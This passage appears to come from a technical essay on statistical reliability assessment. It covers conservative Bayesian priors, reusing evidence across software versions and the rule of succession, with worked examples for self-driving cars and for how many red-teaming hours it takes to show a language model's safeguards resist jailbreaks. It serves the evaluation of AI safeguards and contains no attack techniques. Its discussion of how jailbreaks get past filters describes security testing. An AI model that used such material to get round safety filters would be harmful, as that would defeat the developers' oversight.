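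Computers have also made long tests easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results then matter more. For example, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that 4,602 tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the tests match real use and that the judge catches every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of the harmful answers, the same tests support a limit of only 1 in 500.

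### Prior beliefs and the worst case

When a test finds no failures, conclusions about reliability depend heavily on the prior, yet hardly anyone can defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only one or two beliefs. It then uses whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to deaths caused by self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, and the assessor wants to be 95 percent confident that a self-driving car does no worse. The assessor starts with a confidence θ that the car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers, perhaps because the car has a simple backup system that engineers can verify by ordinary methods.

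Call the human rate p and the much lower goal ε. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, because a car that barely misses the requirement is the unsafe car most likely to pass the test. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is safe enough is very nearly

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

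Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The last column of the table applies the same formula to jailbreaks. In this case, the developer wants 95 percent confidence that a jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours to find on average, and θ is the prior confidence that it takes at least 100,000 hours.

| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Miles without a death | Hours of attack without a jailbreak |
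|---|---|---|
| Classical method, no prior | 275 million | 3,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 755 |
| 50% | 273 million | 2,970 |
| 10% | 476 million | 5,190 |

Starting with 90 percent confidence that a car is far safer than the test is meant to show cuts the required testing by three-quarters. Someone who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs more miles than the classical method requires. For jailbreaks, 90 percent confidence would be hard to defend because UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so about 5,000 hours of testing looks more realistic than 755.

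A single failure greatly increases the amount of testing this method requires. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 243 million under the classical method. Once a death has occurred, the worst prior is one in which the good cars are almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car is not one of them.

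### Evidence from the previous version

Discarding all earlier evidence can be as hard to justify as keeping all of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the habit of doing one or the other. An assessor can instead put a number on their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old, and use it to decide how much weight to give the old version's record.

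Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) did this for an updated car in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*. The old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95 percent confidence given the strong prior. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a language model whose old version withstood 755 hours of attack.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further hours without a jailbreak |
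|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 210 |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 1,900 |

If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the update still adds more than a quarter to the original test. At 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety and has only a weaker, comparative belief about the new one. Driving the old version much further eventually increases the miles the new version needs, because an extremely long clean record is also consistent with a nearly perfect car that the update made worse.

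Evidence can lose most of its value when operating conditions change, even if the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. Given 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They leave the extension to software updates for future work.

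*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new version can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old release produced either 0.1 or 0.001 jailbreaks per hour, with equal probability, and the patch would reduce the higher rate to 0.01 and leave the lower one unchanged. After 100 hours without a jailbreak on the new release, the old prior gives an expected rate of about 0.001 per hour, because a release with a rate of 0.1 would almost certainly have failed by then. The correct figure is about 0.0036, because a release patched to a rate of 0.01 could well have passed the same test.

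A short test is much better at ruling out disasters. In an example from Strigini (2025), 90 percent of new airliner models have a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, and the other 10 percent have a 1 in 100 chance. A passenger on the first flight of a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad models. After 500 safe flights, the risk drops to about 1 in 135,000. Similarly, a few days of attacks can reveal a patch that badly damaged a model's safeguards, but not one that made them slightly worse.

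Clean operation supports much longer forecasts if there is already good reason to think the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate that if prior confidence in the absence of such faults is 90 percent, a clean period gives about 94 percent confidence that a period five times as long will also be clean. Starting from ignorance, the figure would be 17 percent. Reaching 95 percent confidence for a period of equal length requires 82 percent prior confidence. Such high prior confidence might be reasonable for a simple vehicle in a mine, but hardly for a language model. With 7 percent prior confidence, 100 clean hours support 95 percent confidence in only four more.

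Bishop and colleagues measure these periods by the amount of use, which may grow over time. If attackers' monthly effort starts at zero and rises by the same amount each month, a clean year gives even odds of only about five more clean months, because attackers will put as much effort into those five months as they did into the whole year.

### A filter update and a new model

Confidence that a new version is no worse needs a justification, which the design of some filter updates provides. If the developer keeps the old filter running beside the new one and blocks whatever either flags, any attack that gets past both would also have got past the old filter alone. As long as the language model and the mix of attacks stay the same, the new version cannot be worse at blocking attacks, and all the earlier clean hours still count. However, the system will refuse more harmless requests, because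 it now acts on the false alarms of both filters. This design also fits Littlewood and Strigini's advice to keep safety monitors as independent as possible of the main system, so that engineers can understand the effect of each change.

A retrained filter that replaces the old one offers no such guarantee, because it may let through attacks that the old one stopped. The developer can check for this by replaying those attacks. If the new filter blocks all of 3,000 replayed attacks, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share it misses is 1 in 1,000. If attackers make 100 such attempts an hour, up to 0.1 an hour could succeed, which is 100 times a target rate of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Showing that the filter meets the target would take about 300,000 replays with no misses. A small filter can process that many, but the result would cover only the kinds of attack in the replayed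 set.

Further training of the same model is harder to justify because it can change the model's answers to any request. The developer would need evidence that similar rounds of training had not made earlier versions worse when tested with new attacks as well as old ones.

The case for counting tests of the old model is even weaker when the new model is newly pretrained, because even models trained from the same recipe with different seeds have different weaknesses. The only basis for confidence may be how often earlier releases were worse than their predecessors. In the comparison of 72 models for controlling a robotic health attendant, the newer of two models would be less safe about 28 percent of the time. If the developer takes 72 percent as a rough confidence that a new model is no worse, it would need about 2,300 failure-free hours on the new model, even after 755 on the old one. The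 classical test requires 3,000 hours and no prior beliefs about either model, so using the old evidence saves only about 700 hours, which is hardly worth having to justify those beliefs.

### The next release after n broken ones

Past releases can also serve as evidence in a simpler way, with each whole release as one trial. Suppose testers have broken all n releases that they tried. If every release has the same unknown chance q of breaking, and all values of q are equally plausible beforehand, the n results give q a density of (n + 1)qⁿ. Its average is the chance that the next release breaks too:

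(n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. It gives an 80 percent chance that the next release breaks after three broken releases in a row, 92 percent after ten and 97 percent after thirty. After n broken releases, the chance that the next m all break is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m). This is almost the same formula as for a clean period, so a run of broken releases also has roughly even odds of lasting as long again.

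Littlewood and Strigini applied the rule to the opposite case, a development method that had always succeeded, to show that a short run of successes is weak evidence. They doubted that successive products are similar enough for the rule to apply, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

For language models, the result depends heavily on how long the testers try. Suppose they spend up to 40 hours on each release and break all ten releases so far, which take an average of seven hours to break. The developer then adds a layer of protection that raises the average to 300 hours. The rule still gives the next release a 92 percent chance of breaking within 40 hours, but the true chance is about 12 percent. If the testers instead keep going until they succeed, they will eventually break any release that has a jailbreak to find, and the rule does not measure how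 much protection the release offers.

Releases may also be too alike to count separately. If ten releases belong to three families, each with its own shared filters and training data, they may provide little more evidence than three separate trials. The forecast for an unrelated release would then fall from 92 to 80 percent.

The times needed to break each release can be used to test whether the releases are equally hard to break. If they are, and the testers' skill and tools stay the same, every order of those times is equally likely. Five releases that each took longer to break than the last would then occur by chance in only one case in 120, so such a run would be good evidence that the safeguards had improved. UK AISI has published only three such times, and a steady rise across three would occur by chance in one case in six.
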